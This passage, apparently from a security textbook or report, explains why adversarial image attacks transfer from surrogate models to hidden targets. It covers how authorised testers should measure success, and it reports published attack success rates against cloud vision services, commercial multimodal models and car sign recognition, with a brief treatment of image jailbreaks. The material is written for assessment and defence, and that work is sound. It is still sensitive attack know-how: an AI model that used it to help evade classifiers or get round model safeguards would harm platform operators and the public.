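Cosines can also mislead when the target was trained to resist attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that such models largely ignore many pixels, while the cosine counts every pixel. Two of these models may therefore depend on the same few pixels without the cosine showing it.

In a few poisoning experiments, Demontis and colleagues did more damage with an attack prepared on a surrogate than with one prepared on the target itself. The formula doesn't allow for this, because a cosine can't exceed 1. They suggest that the search for an attack can get stuck at a poor solution on a rugged target, while a smoother surrogate leads the search past it. A white-box test therefore doesn't always show the worst case.

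More recent theory has similar limits. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves that its method has an advantage on the hidden model, but only for a single gradient step and under assumptions about how the models' gradients relate. A high cosine gives an assessor good reason to worry about a surrogate, but a low one is not enough to rule the surrogate out.

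### Why separately trained models have the same weak spots

The most influential explanation starts from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $\varphi$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image looks. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and features scaled to have an average of zero, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

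$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\varphi(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second test is fragile. It helps a model classify ordinary photos, but a small alteration can make it count as evidence against the correct label. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so a model learns fragile features alongside robust ones. If two models learn the same fragile features, an alteration that reverses those features will cause both models to misclassify the photo.

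Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks on photos that a person would consider mislabelled. They altered each photo slightly until an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then used that label for training. In the stricter version, the wrong label depended on the right one, so every dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these photos correctly classified 43.7% of unaltered photos from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and 64.4% from a reduced version of ImageNet. Networks trained on the original photos got 95.3% and 96.6%.

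Random guessing would have scored 10% on CIFAR-10, and learning from the visible content would have led the new network to the wrong answers. The alterations must therefore have contained information that also helps to classify normal photos, rather than merely exploiting quirks of the first network.

The researchers then linked this result to transfer by training networks of five designs on mislabelled photos made with ResNet-50, a common image network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the designs that did better on normal photos. That fits the theory, although five designs is a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. They cite work by Nakkiran, who built examples that did not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify normal photos from them. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of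 one model and are of little use against a hidden target.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) later found that attacks transfer better from adversarially trained models than from ordinary ones. This would be unexpected if fragile features alone explained transfer, because adversarial training is a defence that teaches a model on altered inputs so that it relies less on those features. The paper's explanation is that adversarially trained models respond more to meaningful parts of an object, which other models also use, while ordinary models concentrate on local details that may be peculiar to them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) may help reconcile this result with the earlier one. It argues that fragile and robust features are entangled, so an alteration that looks like noise can still be related to features that people would recognise.

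Similar training data matters under either explanation because the features come from the data, not from a particular network. Two networks trained on separate samples from the same source can learn the same patterns, which fits the finding that the digit attacks worked across separate training sets. For linear models, the simplest case, *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that transfer depends directly on how similar the two models are.

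Researchers can also look for similarity inside the models. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, its representation of that input. Two networks' lists can differ in length and order, so comparing them number by number makes no sense. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) instead compares how each network's representations relate to one another. The researcher gives both networks the same images, subtracts each network's average representation from its representation of each image, and measures how similar the results are for every pair of images. CKA then scores how well the two networks' sets of similarities match, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect match. The score rises if both networks represent a fox as similar to a dog and different from a bus, even if the numbers in their representations differ.

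Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used CKA to compare surrogates with target models that answer questions about images. The surrogates were two versions of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with captions, and the targets were two open models, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL-3.5. They compared the last five layers of each image encoder, the part that turns a picture into a representation, on 1,000 captioned photos. The surrogates and targets were not most alike at their last layers. Between the larger CLIP model and InternVL-3.5, for example, some pairs of slightly earlier layers matched better.

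This matters because most earlier attacks on such systems targeted only the surrogate's last layer, where the attack may fit the surrogate too closely. The CKA comparison can't show by itself that similar layers cause transfer, and nobody outside the companies can run it on commercial models, because their layers are hidden. But the same researchers found that targeting several late image layers, with the rest of the attack unchanged, raised its average success rate on six commercial models from 60.7% to 71.2%.

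Language models show a similar link between representations and transfer. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 380 pairs of models with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. It found no highly similar pair with weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer.

### Why averaging helps

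Idika and Akturk (2021), in *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, object that most explanations of transfer examine the models and neglect the method that produced the alteration. A benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, shows how much the method matters. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a basic attack that took one large step fooled the surrogate 49.2% of the time, and a version that took many small steps fooled it 99.6% of the time. But against VGG-16, an older network, the one-step attack succeeded 54.6% of the time and the many-step attack only 36.5%, because the many-step attack had fitted its alterations too closely to the surrogate.

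Averaging counters this. Suppose that each model's gradient consists of a part that all the models share and a part peculiar to that model, and that the peculiar parts are unrelated. When an attacker averages the gradients of $k$ surrogates, the shared part stays the same while the peculiar parts largely cancel. If one surrogate has a cosine of 0.3 with the target, the average of $k$ equally good surrogates has a cosine of

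$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3 + 0.7/k}}.$$

Four surrogates raise the cosine to about 0.44. In the earlier example, the transfer attack used a change of length 0.5 and fell short of the required rise of 0.5. The attacker would need twelve surrogates to succeed with a change of the same length. The cosine cannot exceed 0.55 with any number of surrogates, because the target has peculiarities of its own. In practice, the surrogates may also share peculiarities that the target lacks, especially if they belong to one family of models, and averaging does not remove those.

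This calculation can't fully explain the results Liu and colleagues got with several surrogates, because the gradients in their tests were almost at right angles. A single step along the combined gradient didn't make targeted attacks transfer any better. A long search did much better because it could keep adjusting the alteration until it worked on several networks at once. When such a search used four surrogates, the fifth network classified at most 6% of the resulting untargeted examples correctly, even though the alterations were smaller than those made on a single surrogate.

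Varying the input works for much the same reason. An attacker can compute the gradient on several shifted, cropped or slightly noisy copies of the photo and average the results, so that the alteration is less likely to work only at one exact position. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, averaging over nearby versions of the input raised one method's success rate against VGG-16 from 57.9% to 70.8%, with the same single surrogate. Nie and colleagues found gains from averaging over inputs and over surrogates, though going from three surrogates to four improved the result by less than one percentage point.

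### Chosen labels, different data and different designs

A targeted attack has to land in the region where the target gives one particular wrong label, not just leave the region where it gives the correct one, and models agree less about where the wrong-label regions lie. On the maps of the anemone fish, the three closely related networks all gave "orange" as the first wrong label along the gradient, but further out even they disagreed. Each map contained at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so a targeted attack aiming for any of the others, at least 97.9% of the total, would have failed at every point on that map.

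Liu and colleagues also mapped a targeted example they had prepared on four networks. The regions for the chosen label lined up well across those four. The fifth network's region was in roughly the same place but much smaller, so an alteration that worked on the other four could easily miss it.

Attacks transfer less well between models trained on different data, because the models learn different patterns. A surrogate trained on holiday snapshots may not have learned the details that the marketplace's classifier uses to recognise a knife, so an alteration that hides the surrogate's cues may not hide the classifier's cues. Differences in labels make targeted attacks harder still, since the surrogate may not have the label that the attacker wants.

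Differences in design can have a similar effect. The many-step attack that fooled VGG-16 36.5% of the time succeeded only 7.5% of the time against a vision transformer, which splits a photo into patches and compares them with one another, whereas ResNet-50 and VGG-16 both scan a photo with small filters. But a shared design does not reliably predict transfer. *Defense That Attacks* found strong transfer between small and large versions of several networks, but Liu and colleagues found that examples made on VGG-16 fooled one ResNet slightly more often than examples made on two larger versions of that ResNet.

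A low success rate also does not prove that a different design protects the target. Another method in the same benchmark, also starting from ResNet-50, fooled the same transformer 46.3% of the time, so an assessor who had tried only the basic attack would have underestimated the risk about sixfold.

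## Testing whether attacks transfer to a deployed system

An assessor who knows the surrogate and the attack method can roughly estimate the risk, but measuring it requires testing the deployed system. Published success rates for such tests range from zero to 97%, partly because the attacks and targets differ and partly because the testers counted successes differently.

### Planning an authorised test

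Suppose the marketplace hires a tester to find out whether a seller could get knife photos past its classifier. The tester needs written permission from the marketplace and, if the marketplace rents the classifier, from the supplier too. They agree on how many photos the tester may send, which accounts the tester may use, and who takes down any listing that gets through.

The goal in the threat model is already one that anyone can check, but the tester also needs a rule for doubtful cases. If the classifier labels a knife "kitchenware" and the site publishes the listing, the seller has succeeded, even though the label is arguably correct. Testers who decide such cases after seeing the results may favour the answer they expected.

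Before altering anything, the tester uploads ordinary knife photos. The site will accept some of them, and accepting an altered version of one of these later would not show that the attack worked. The tester can set these photos aside, keep 200 that the site rejects, and report the natural error rate separately. The marketplace also needs that rate, because a seller can exploit natural errors without any attack.

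Skipping this step can badly distort a result. The benchmark of attacks on image classifiers by Wang and colleagues counts every wrong label as a success. The basic many-step attack scored 39.7% against a model trained to resist attacks, slightly higher than its score against VGG-16, an ordinary model. One of the strongest methods scored 49.7% against the resistant model and 84.6% against VGG-16. Since a weak attack is unlikely to work better on a resistant model than on an ordinary one, the resistant model probably gets many unaltered photos wrong. Any attack on it would then start from a score of nearly 40%.

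The surrogates should be models that the seller could obtain, such as public networks and perhaps a network trained on photos from the internet. Since success varies widely between surrogates and methods, the tester should try several combinations and report every result. The success rate of the best of twenty combinations overstates what a seller without trial queries can expect, because that seller cannot find out which one is best. The tester can avoid this by naming, before the first upload, the combination that a well-informed seller would pick.

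The budget covers working time, computing and queries. The tester has to send 200 photos, even though the seller in the threat model loses their account after three are rejected. The test fits the threat model if the tester finishes preparing every photo before sending any, because the uploads then measure the attack without improving it, and the simulated attacker has still made no trial queries. If the tester adjusts the method after seeing the first 50 results, the remaining 150 measure a query-based attack.

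The photos should also be uploaded as ordinary image files through the page that sellers use. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies evaluate alterations held in memory as exact decimal numbers, whereas a real attacker has to save the picture as a PNG or JPG file. Saving rounds the pixel values, and JPG compression changes them further, so an alteration that works in memory may no longer work in the uploaded file.

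### Turning a count into a range

Suppose 14 of the 200 altered photos appear in public listings. The observed success rate is 7%, but another 200 photos would probably give a slightly different figure. A Wilson interval gives a range for the underlying rate. With an observed share $\hat p$ from $n$ attempts, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

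where $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For $\hat p = 0.07$ and $n = 200$, the centre is 0.078 and the distance to either end is 0.036, so the interval runs from about 4% to 11%. If the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

Suppose instead that the tester sends 100 photos and none gets through. An attack with a true success rate of 3% fails 100 times in a row with probability $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%, so the tester still can't rule out a rate of about 3%. At that rate, a gang that uploads 1,000 photos gets about 30 knives onto the site. To rule out rates above 1% with the same confidence, the tester would need about 300 attempts without a success.

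The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Ten altered versions of each of 20 photos make 200 uploads, but if the knife in one photo is hard to recognise, all ten versions of that photo may get through. The true uncertainty is then closer to that of a test with 20 photos. The interval also covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for errors from choosing a poor surrogate or missing a better attack method, which can be much larger.

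### The test of four cloud services in 2022

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran what they describe as the first large systematic test of transfer attacks on commercial services. They attacked the image-recognition services of Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. They paid the normal fees and told the companies about the experiment, and AWS and Baidu confirmed receiving the notice. The results are now out of date because they describe the services as they were then, but the paper remains a good guide to the practical problems.

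The researchers combined nine attack methods with surrogates that differed in design, depth and training, which gave 180 settings. The surrogates were image networks from the ResNet, VGG and Inception families. Some started from a public network trained on all of ImageNet, while others were trained from scratch. The training data was either plain photos or a set enlarged with distorted or adversarial copies. For the object-recognition task, the researchers took 20 photos from each of ten ImageNet classes and altered these 200 seed images under every setting, which produced 36,000 images. They did the same for a second task, recognising a person's gender.

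Mao and colleagues found it difficult to decide whether an object-recognition attack had worked, because the services did not use ImageNet's labels. For example, AWS labelled a picture of the digit zero "Text", "Number" and "Symbol", which are all correct but don't include "zero". So they looked at what each service returned for the unaltered photos and listed by hand the labels they would accept for each class.

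The services also returned several labels, each with a confidence score. For a photo of a baseball, AWS gave "Sports" 91.7%, "Sphere" 86.7% and "Baseball" 78.9%. Checking only the top label would have counted this as an error. Mao and colleagues instead ignored labels below a minimum score and checked whether any of the rest was acceptable. They set the minimum at 50% for Google and AWS, and at 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, which gave low scores to many of their labels.

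An altered image counted as misclassified if the service returned no acceptable label for its true class. It counted as matched if the service returned a label for the wrong class that the surrogate had chosen. An image could be matched without being misclassified, because a service could return labels for both classes. The results below are averaged over all settings with ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Minimum score for a label | Misclassified | Matched the surrogate's wrong class |
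|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% |

An attacker who picked a setting at random could expect these rates, so the researchers treat them as representing an inexperienced attacker. A skilled attacker would do better. The misclassification rates also include any photos that a service would have misclassified without an attack.

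Mao and colleagues explicitly discourage using the table to rank the services. They tested only ten classes of the thousands these services recognise, wrote the lists of acceptable labels themselves, and applied different minimum scores. A list that is too short makes a service look more vulnerable to misclassification than it is, while one that accepts broad terms, such as "sport" for a baseball, makes it look safer. The order also changes with the attacker's goal. Alibaba had the lowest misclassification rate but almost the highest matching rate, and the order was different again for the gender task.

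The study also checked whether conclusions from laboratory models held for commercial ones, and some did. As in earlier tests, attacks that took one large step transferred better than attacks that took many small ones, by about seven percentage points for the best-known pair. The claim that targeted attacks almost never transfer held only in part, since every service sometimes returned the same wrong class as the surrogate.

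Other laboratory conclusions did not hold up as well against the cloud services. Demontis and colleagues had found that simpler surrogates work better against trained models. In Mao and colleagues' tests on the object task, however, the depth of a ResNet surrogate made no clear difference, and a 16-layer VGG network did about eight points better than both shallower and deeper versions. These findings only partly conflict, because Demontis and colleagues defined complexity by how much a surrogate's loss varied, while Mao and colleagues counted layers. A 2018 laboratory study by Su and colleagues had found that attacks made on VGG surrogates transferred to all targets, while those made on other surrogates rarely worked outside their own family, but no family dominated against the cloud services. Continuing to alter an image until the surrogate's raw score for the wrong label was far above the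 next-highest score did not reliably help either.

Starting from a public pretrained network lowered the attacks' misclassification rate by about two points but raised their matching rate by about two. An assessor therefore can't assume that a more accurate surrogate makes every kind of attack stronger, even though it presumably resembles the target more closely.

Two features of the design weaken these comparisons. First, each pixel could change by up to 10% of the range from black to white, which is enough for people to notice some noise, so the researchers call the experiment a stress test. Second, the nine methods used very different amounts of that allowance. Methods that search for the smallest sufficient change transferred worst, and the total size of the change had a correlation above 0.8 with the misclassification rate. Some of the apparent advantage of certain methods over others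 may therefore come from making larger changes, not from how sophisticated the methods are.

In a further experiment that supports this reading, the researchers shifted every value in a photo up or down by the full 10% at random, without computing a gradient, and repeated this until the result fooled a surrogate or they had tried 1,000 times. Google misclassified 39.1% of these images, Baidu 36.7%, Alibaba 25.4% and AWS 16.5%, well above the averages in the table. Noise this large may damage an image enough to cause misclassification on its own. A tester can check for that by sending a second batch with random noise of the same size, without selecting images that fool a surrogate, and counting only the difference between the two batches as evidence of transfer.

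### Commercial models in 2026

More recent tests attack multimodal models, which take pictures and text and answer in sentences. Testers no longer have to deal with mismatched labels, but they have to judge whether a sentence shows that the attack worked. The usual goal is to alter a source image so that the model describes a different image, called the target. For example, a model given an altered photo of a butterfly might describe a person asleep in bed with several cats.

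In September 2026, Nie and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models that they class as frontier systems, with rates on individual models ranging from 62.3% to 85.7%. They used 1,000 source photos and drew the target images at random from a separate collection. Two earlier methods that used the same three surrogates, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, averaged 36.2% and 44.0%. The strongest earlier method, which used an additional surrogate, averaged 65.5%. The researchers finished the images before sending anything to the commercial models, so these were transfer attacks in the strict sense.

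The alterations could change each pixel value by up to 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range. On a subset of six models, the attack's average success rate fell from 81.4% at a limit of 16 steps to 67.3% at 12 and 47.7% at 8. The rate for one of the six, Kimi K2.5, fell from 79.7% to 25.0%. An assessor who expects a second check to catch visible noise should use the rates for the smaller alterations.

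The researchers had each model describe the altered picture and the target image, then asked a language model to rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success. Scores from 0.5 to 0.7 mean the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, so a success need not be a close match. The success rate fell as the researchers raised the threshold, and for many models it came close to zero at the strictest settings.

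In a separate experiment with a simpler measure, Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about altered pictures and scored the answers against known correct ones. Average accuracy dropped from 60.7% on unaltered pictures to 16.1% on altered ones. This result is consistent with the similarity scores and easier to interpret because it has an unaltered baseline.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) measures what an attacker gains by querying the target. The attacker covers parts of a picture, asks a model to describe what remains, and uses the changes in its answers to decide where alterations would matter most. The attacker queries a public model in the transfer version and the target in the query-assisted version, which takes 121 queries per picture. Both versions compute the alterations on surrogate models.

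| Target | Transfer only | With 121 queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% |

The queries raised the success rate by four to six percentage points. With only 100 picture pairs, the gain on any one model could be due to chance. For GPT-5, the 95% intervals overlap, at 86% to 97% without queries and 92% to 99% with them. Chance is a less likely explanation given that the gain appeared on all three models. Counting the pictures on which only one version of the attack worked would be a better test than comparing two separate intervals. Even if the gain is real, a limit on queries would have prevented few of the successes against these models.

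The 2022 and 2026 figures don't show that commercial systems have become far easier to attack, because the targets, the goals and the definitions of success all changed, and Mao and colleagues averaged over many weak settings. Nie and colleagues provide a more informative comparison, because they tested every method on the same ten models with the same limit on changes to each pixel. Two methods published in 2025 succeeded 0.6% and 2.1% of the time, M-Attack and FOA-Attack (also from 2025) reached 36.2% and 44.0%, and the newest reached 77.1%. Attackers' methods, including their choice of surrogates, therefore improved a great deal in under two years.

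Some caution is warranted when a method's inventors compare it with its rivals. Wang and colleagues reran more than a hundred published attacks on image classifiers under uniform settings and found that some newer methods did not beat established ones. They conclude that some of the earlier comparisons were probably unfair. None of the studies discussed here includes a comparable independent check of the 2026 attacks on commercial multimodal models, so the size of each new method's lead is less certain than the general rise in attack success.

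### Attacks that failed to transfer

The best-known contrary evidence is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024), which studies jailbreaks delivered as images. Nie and colleagues cite it for the observation that attacks often lose much of their effect on models the attacker has not seen. They also cite a 2026 paper by Lin, Paren and colleagues that proposes a way to make image jailbreaks transfer, so researchers are still working on the problem.

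The failure to find transferable jailbreaks is compatible with a 77.1% success rate for changed descriptions, because the two attacks have different goals. A model that mistakes a butterfly for a sleeping person is still giving an ordinary, helpful answer, whereas a jailbreak has to make the model give an answer it was trained to refuse. Nie and colleagues tested descriptions, questions and, in one experiment, content moderation, but not jailbreaks. Their success rate therefore doesn't estimate how often a picture could make a commercial model produce forbidden text.

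Transfer also fails in tests of the easier goal. ByteDance's Seed 2.0, one of the 14 other models that Nie and colleagues attacked, described the intended scene 49.2% of the time, compared with an average of 81.7%. In the classifier benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the strongest targeted attack in one group made one undefended network give the chosen label to 93.6% of photos. The same attack succeeded less than 3% of the time against four of the benchmark's five defences but 86.8% of the time against the fifth, so an assessor can infer little from the mere presence of a defence.

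A failed attack rules out only the method and surrogate that the tester tried. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6, FOA-Attack 20%, and their own transfer attack 64%. A tester who tried only the first two might have concluded that the model was fairly resistant. A report of failed transfer should therefore name the methods, the surrogates and the test date, since the result can become outdated as soon as somebody publishes a better attack.

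### Why two tests of one model can disagree

Nie and colleagues also tried M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded 42.8% of the time, compared with 9% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's smaller study. Both studies allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 steps. Chance can't explain the gap, because the smaller study used 100 picture pairs, which gives a 95% interval of 5% to 16%. The definition of success can't explain it either, because the smaller study accepted a similarity of 0.3 while Nie and colleagues required more than 0.5, and the looser threshold should have raised the smaller study's rate.

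The remaining possible explanations include differences in the surrogates, image size, the language model that judged the descriptions, and changes to the service between the tests. It isn't clear from the published accounts which of these caused the difference. An assessor who had read only one of the two papers would not have known from it that the rate could differ almost fivefold.

Many disagreements arise simply because the tests gave the attacker different access. The query-assisted rates above apply to an attacker who can send the target 121 queries per image. At a bank that allows three attempts, the transfer-only rates apply instead. Before comparing two success rates, an assessor should check that the attackers match on the four axes of Suya and colleagues.

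A fair comparison also requires attacks to use similar effort, which papers often measure by the number of steps in the search. Step counts can mislead because a step may take far longer in one method than in another. Nie and colleagues gave the methods they compared 300 steps by default. On one graphics card, their own method took about 245 seconds per picture and the earlier MPCAttack about 79. Across six commercial models, their method had a success rate of 81.4%, compared with 69.7% for MPCAttack. When they cut their method's work per step so that it took about 86 seconds, its success rate fell to 71.7%, which removed most of its lead. The extra three minutes or so hardly matter to a fraudster preparing one picture, but they would add more than five years of computing on one card for someone altering a million. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend that studies report how much computation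 attacks use, since many recent attacks get their gains by calculating more gradients.

The choice of test photos also affects the result. Mao and colleagues found that, on every service, photos a surrogate already misclassified made better starting points than photos it recognised, so a test set full of awkward photos will produce a high success rate. Whether such a test set is realistic depends on the attacker. The marketplace seller can photograph the knife in poor light or half out of its sheath, so a test limited to clear photos would understate the risk. The bank's fraudster has to match one victim's document and has far less choice. The tester should pick inputs as the attacker would and describe how they did it.

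Automatic judges also make errors. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared 300 of their judge's verdicts with people's and found that they agreed on 93.7%, so about 19 differed. An error rate of 6% hardly changes the conclusion when the attack success rate is 93%, but if the true rate were 2%, it could produce more false successes than real ones. When successes are rare, a person should check all of them and a sample of the failures.

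A single success threshold can also hide how partial the successes are. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy gave each target image three keywords and checked how many the model's description mentioned or implied. In the transfer-only attack on GPT-5, which counted as 93% successful, 88% of descriptions matched at least one keyword and 19% matched all three. The 88% figure may be enough for an attacker who only wants the model to miss what is really in the picture, but the 19% figure is a better guide for one who needs a specific false description.

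Finally, the model may change after the test. Nie and colleagues warn that results for one version do not carry over to others in the same family, and that updates to a service can alter its answers. A model's name may also not show which version was tested. Their "Gemini 3.1" was a preview of the small Flash-Lite version, and their main results list Grok 4.3 while their table of model identifiers gives only Grok 4.1 Fast. Results also depend on settings. Their attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% when the model reasoned at length before answering, so the test should use the settings that customers get.

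The tester should record the exact version, the date and the settings, and keep the altered pictures. Sending the same pictures again after an update takes little effort and shows whether the old attack still works. It can't show that the new version is safe, because the attacker may prepare new pictures with newer surrogates. Checking the new version against those attacks requires a fresh test.

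### From a fooled model to a defeated system

All the rates from 2022 and 2026 concern a model's answers, but the marketplace and the bank care about what their systems do with those answers. Suppose the classifier gives 14 of the 200 altered knife photos a harmless label, but the site also scans each listing's title and description for weapon-related words. If that scan stops ten of the 14, four photos reach the public. The model's error rate under attack is then 7%, while the attack's success rate against the system is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 5%.

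The tester can only learn this by submitting complete listings, with text like that a seller would write to avoid attention. Multiplying the classifier's failure rate by the text scan's usual failure rate would give the wrong answer if the two are related. A seller who takes the trouble to alter a photo will probably also avoid the word "knife", so the scan may catch a much smaller share of these listings than of ordinary ones.

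A system can also be easier to defeat than its response to one photo suggests. If the seller can try three photos before losing the account, and each independently has a 7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.93^3$, or about 20%. The chances are unlikely to be independent, though, since the classifier will probably reject all three photos of a knife it recognises easily. The tester should therefore simulate accounts with three photos each and count how many get a knife onto the site.

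Other parts of a system can prevent attackers from exploiting a model's weakness. If a bank's app accepts only pictures it has just taken with the phone's camera, a fraudster can't submit an image file with altered pixels without bypassing the app. The tester needs to find out whether that restriction holds. If it does, success rates from tests that upload files overstate the danger, and the relevant test is whether a person can fool the model with something they wear or hold in front of the camera.

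The model's answer may also reveal the attack. Some responses that Nie and colleagues collected called the altered picture surreal or digitally manipulated while still naming objects from the target image. A judge that compares subjects can count such an answer as a success, even though a company that sends any picture described this way to staff would have stopped the attack.

For each attempt, the tester should record the result of every stage, including the model's label, any later checks and any human review, and whether the attacker reached the goal. The number of attempts that reached the goal gives the success rate for the threat model. From the results of each stage, the marketplace can see that its classifier failed 14 times and that a word scan caught ten of those failures, though a more careful seller might evade the scan.

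## Assessing security harm

A tester who records every stage of an attack can give the assessor a success rate for the whole system. To estimate the security harm, the assessor then identifies which decision uses the system's wrong output, which checks come before that decision takes effect, and what the decision would damage.

### From a wrong output to an incident

Grosse and colleagues sort attackers' goals into availability, integrity and confidentiality, which describe damage to the model. The damage to the organisation may fall into a different category. A malicious program that gets past a scanner has so far harmed only the scanner's integrity. The company then loses confidentiality if the program copies customer records, or availability if it encrypts the company's files. Where a model steers a vehicle or opens a door, a wrong output can also injure someone, so physical safety needs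 its own category. An assessor who considers only the damage to the model would record all of these incidents as "integrity", without showing how serious they are.

The expected harm over a year, say, is

$$H = N \cdot s \cdot r \cdot L,$$

where $N$ is the number of attacks, $s$ is the share that produce the wrong output, $r$ is the share of those wrong outputs that get past every later check, and $L$ is the average loss from one incident. In the marketplace test, $s$ was 14 out of 200 and $r$ was 4 out of 14. Most published success rates are estimates of $s$ alone. The other three numbers depend on the operator and its attackers, so two companies that rent the same model can suffer very different harm from the same attack. If one incident could be far worse than the rest, the assessor should report it separately, because an average hides it.

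### Malware, spam and phishing detectors

A mail filter decides whether a message reaches its recipient, and a malware scanner decides whether a program may run. The attacker needs only a way to deliver the message or file. Often they don't learn what the system decided, because a message the filter deleted looks the same to the sender as one the recipient ignored.

Some attackers can overcome this lack of feedback. A phisher can open a mailbox with the same provider and send test messages to it. A malware author can buy a scanner that is on general sale and test files on a private machine. A phisher whose fake page starts collecting passwords also learns that some messages arrived. The assessor should therefore find out who else can use the same detector, just as the bank had to ask about its supplier's other customers. Attackers get the least feedback from a detector that one organisation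 built for its own mail and shares with nobody.

*SpacePhish* provides the best evidence on realistic changes, which lowered detection of phishing pages by 3% to 10%. Even a small drop in detection can greatly increase the number of incidents. Suppose a filter stops 98% of 100,000 phishing messages, so that 2,000 arrive. If an alteration lowers the detection rate to 93%, 7,000 arrive. If 2% of the recipients enter their passwords and a second login step stops nine out of ten of the resulting break-ins, the phisher compromises 14 accounts instead of 4. Incidents rise by a factor of 3.5 when detection falls by only five percentage points, because the harm depends on the messages that the filter misses. The second login step cuts the harm tenfold, so removing it would do more damage than the alteration did.

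Real attackers evade detectors. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of evasion attacks on systems in use, and the security company's phishing data from 2022 contained decades-old tricks. Whether an attacker computed a gradient affects the assessor's estimate of how many people could mount the attack, but it doesn't affect $L$, because a stolen password harms the victim equally either way.

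These attackers also have to keep the attack working. A malware author can't change bytes the program needs to run, and a phishing page that no longer resembles the bank's website won't collect many passwords. Speed matters too, because a supplier that notices a pattern can block it for all its customers. This hurts a gang that planned to send a million messages but does little to stop an attacker who needs to get one file into one hospital. The lack of feedback hurts that attacker more, because a failed first attempt may put the hospital's staff on guard.

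An attacker may also want the detector to block too much. If a filter starts rejecting genuine invoices, the company loses mail it needs, and staff may switch the filter off. Attackers may also try to slow the model down, which can delay every message. Tests that count only missed attacks don't measure either harm.

### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Many new cars have a camera and a model that recognises traffic signs and shows them to the driver. An attacker can put stickers on a real sign so that the car misses it (a hiding attack) or put up a printed poster so that the car reports a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack). The makers keep their models secret, so researchers prepare these attacks on public models.

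Early results suggested that cars were vulnerable. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs could consistently fool one commercial system in real driving. Three other attacks, RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022), hid signs from research models they were not designed to attack, with success rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% respectively. The FTE paper also reported success against one commercial car, which it did not identify.

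Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested all three attacks on four recent cars, using stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. One car recognised both types of sign and the others recognised one each, which gave five targets. The inventors had not published their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. Under the original papers' conditions, the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better, so errors in the rebuilding are unlikely to explain the results on the cars. The researchers prepared each attack on two surrogate models and drove past each altered sign three times.

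| Attack | Success on other research models | Commercial targets fooled, YOLO v5 as surrogate | Commercial targets fooled, Faster R-CNN as surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attack with the best laboratory results never worked, while the one with the worst laboratory results fooled a car on all three runs.

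Part of the explanation may be that many cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. For a hiding attack to work on such a car, the car has to miss the sign at every moment on the approach when it might detect it. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once. If there are $n$ such moments and the attack works at each with an independent probability $p$, the chances of success are

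$$p^n \ \text{for hiding} \quad \text{and} \quad 1-(1-p)^n \ \text{for appearing}.$$

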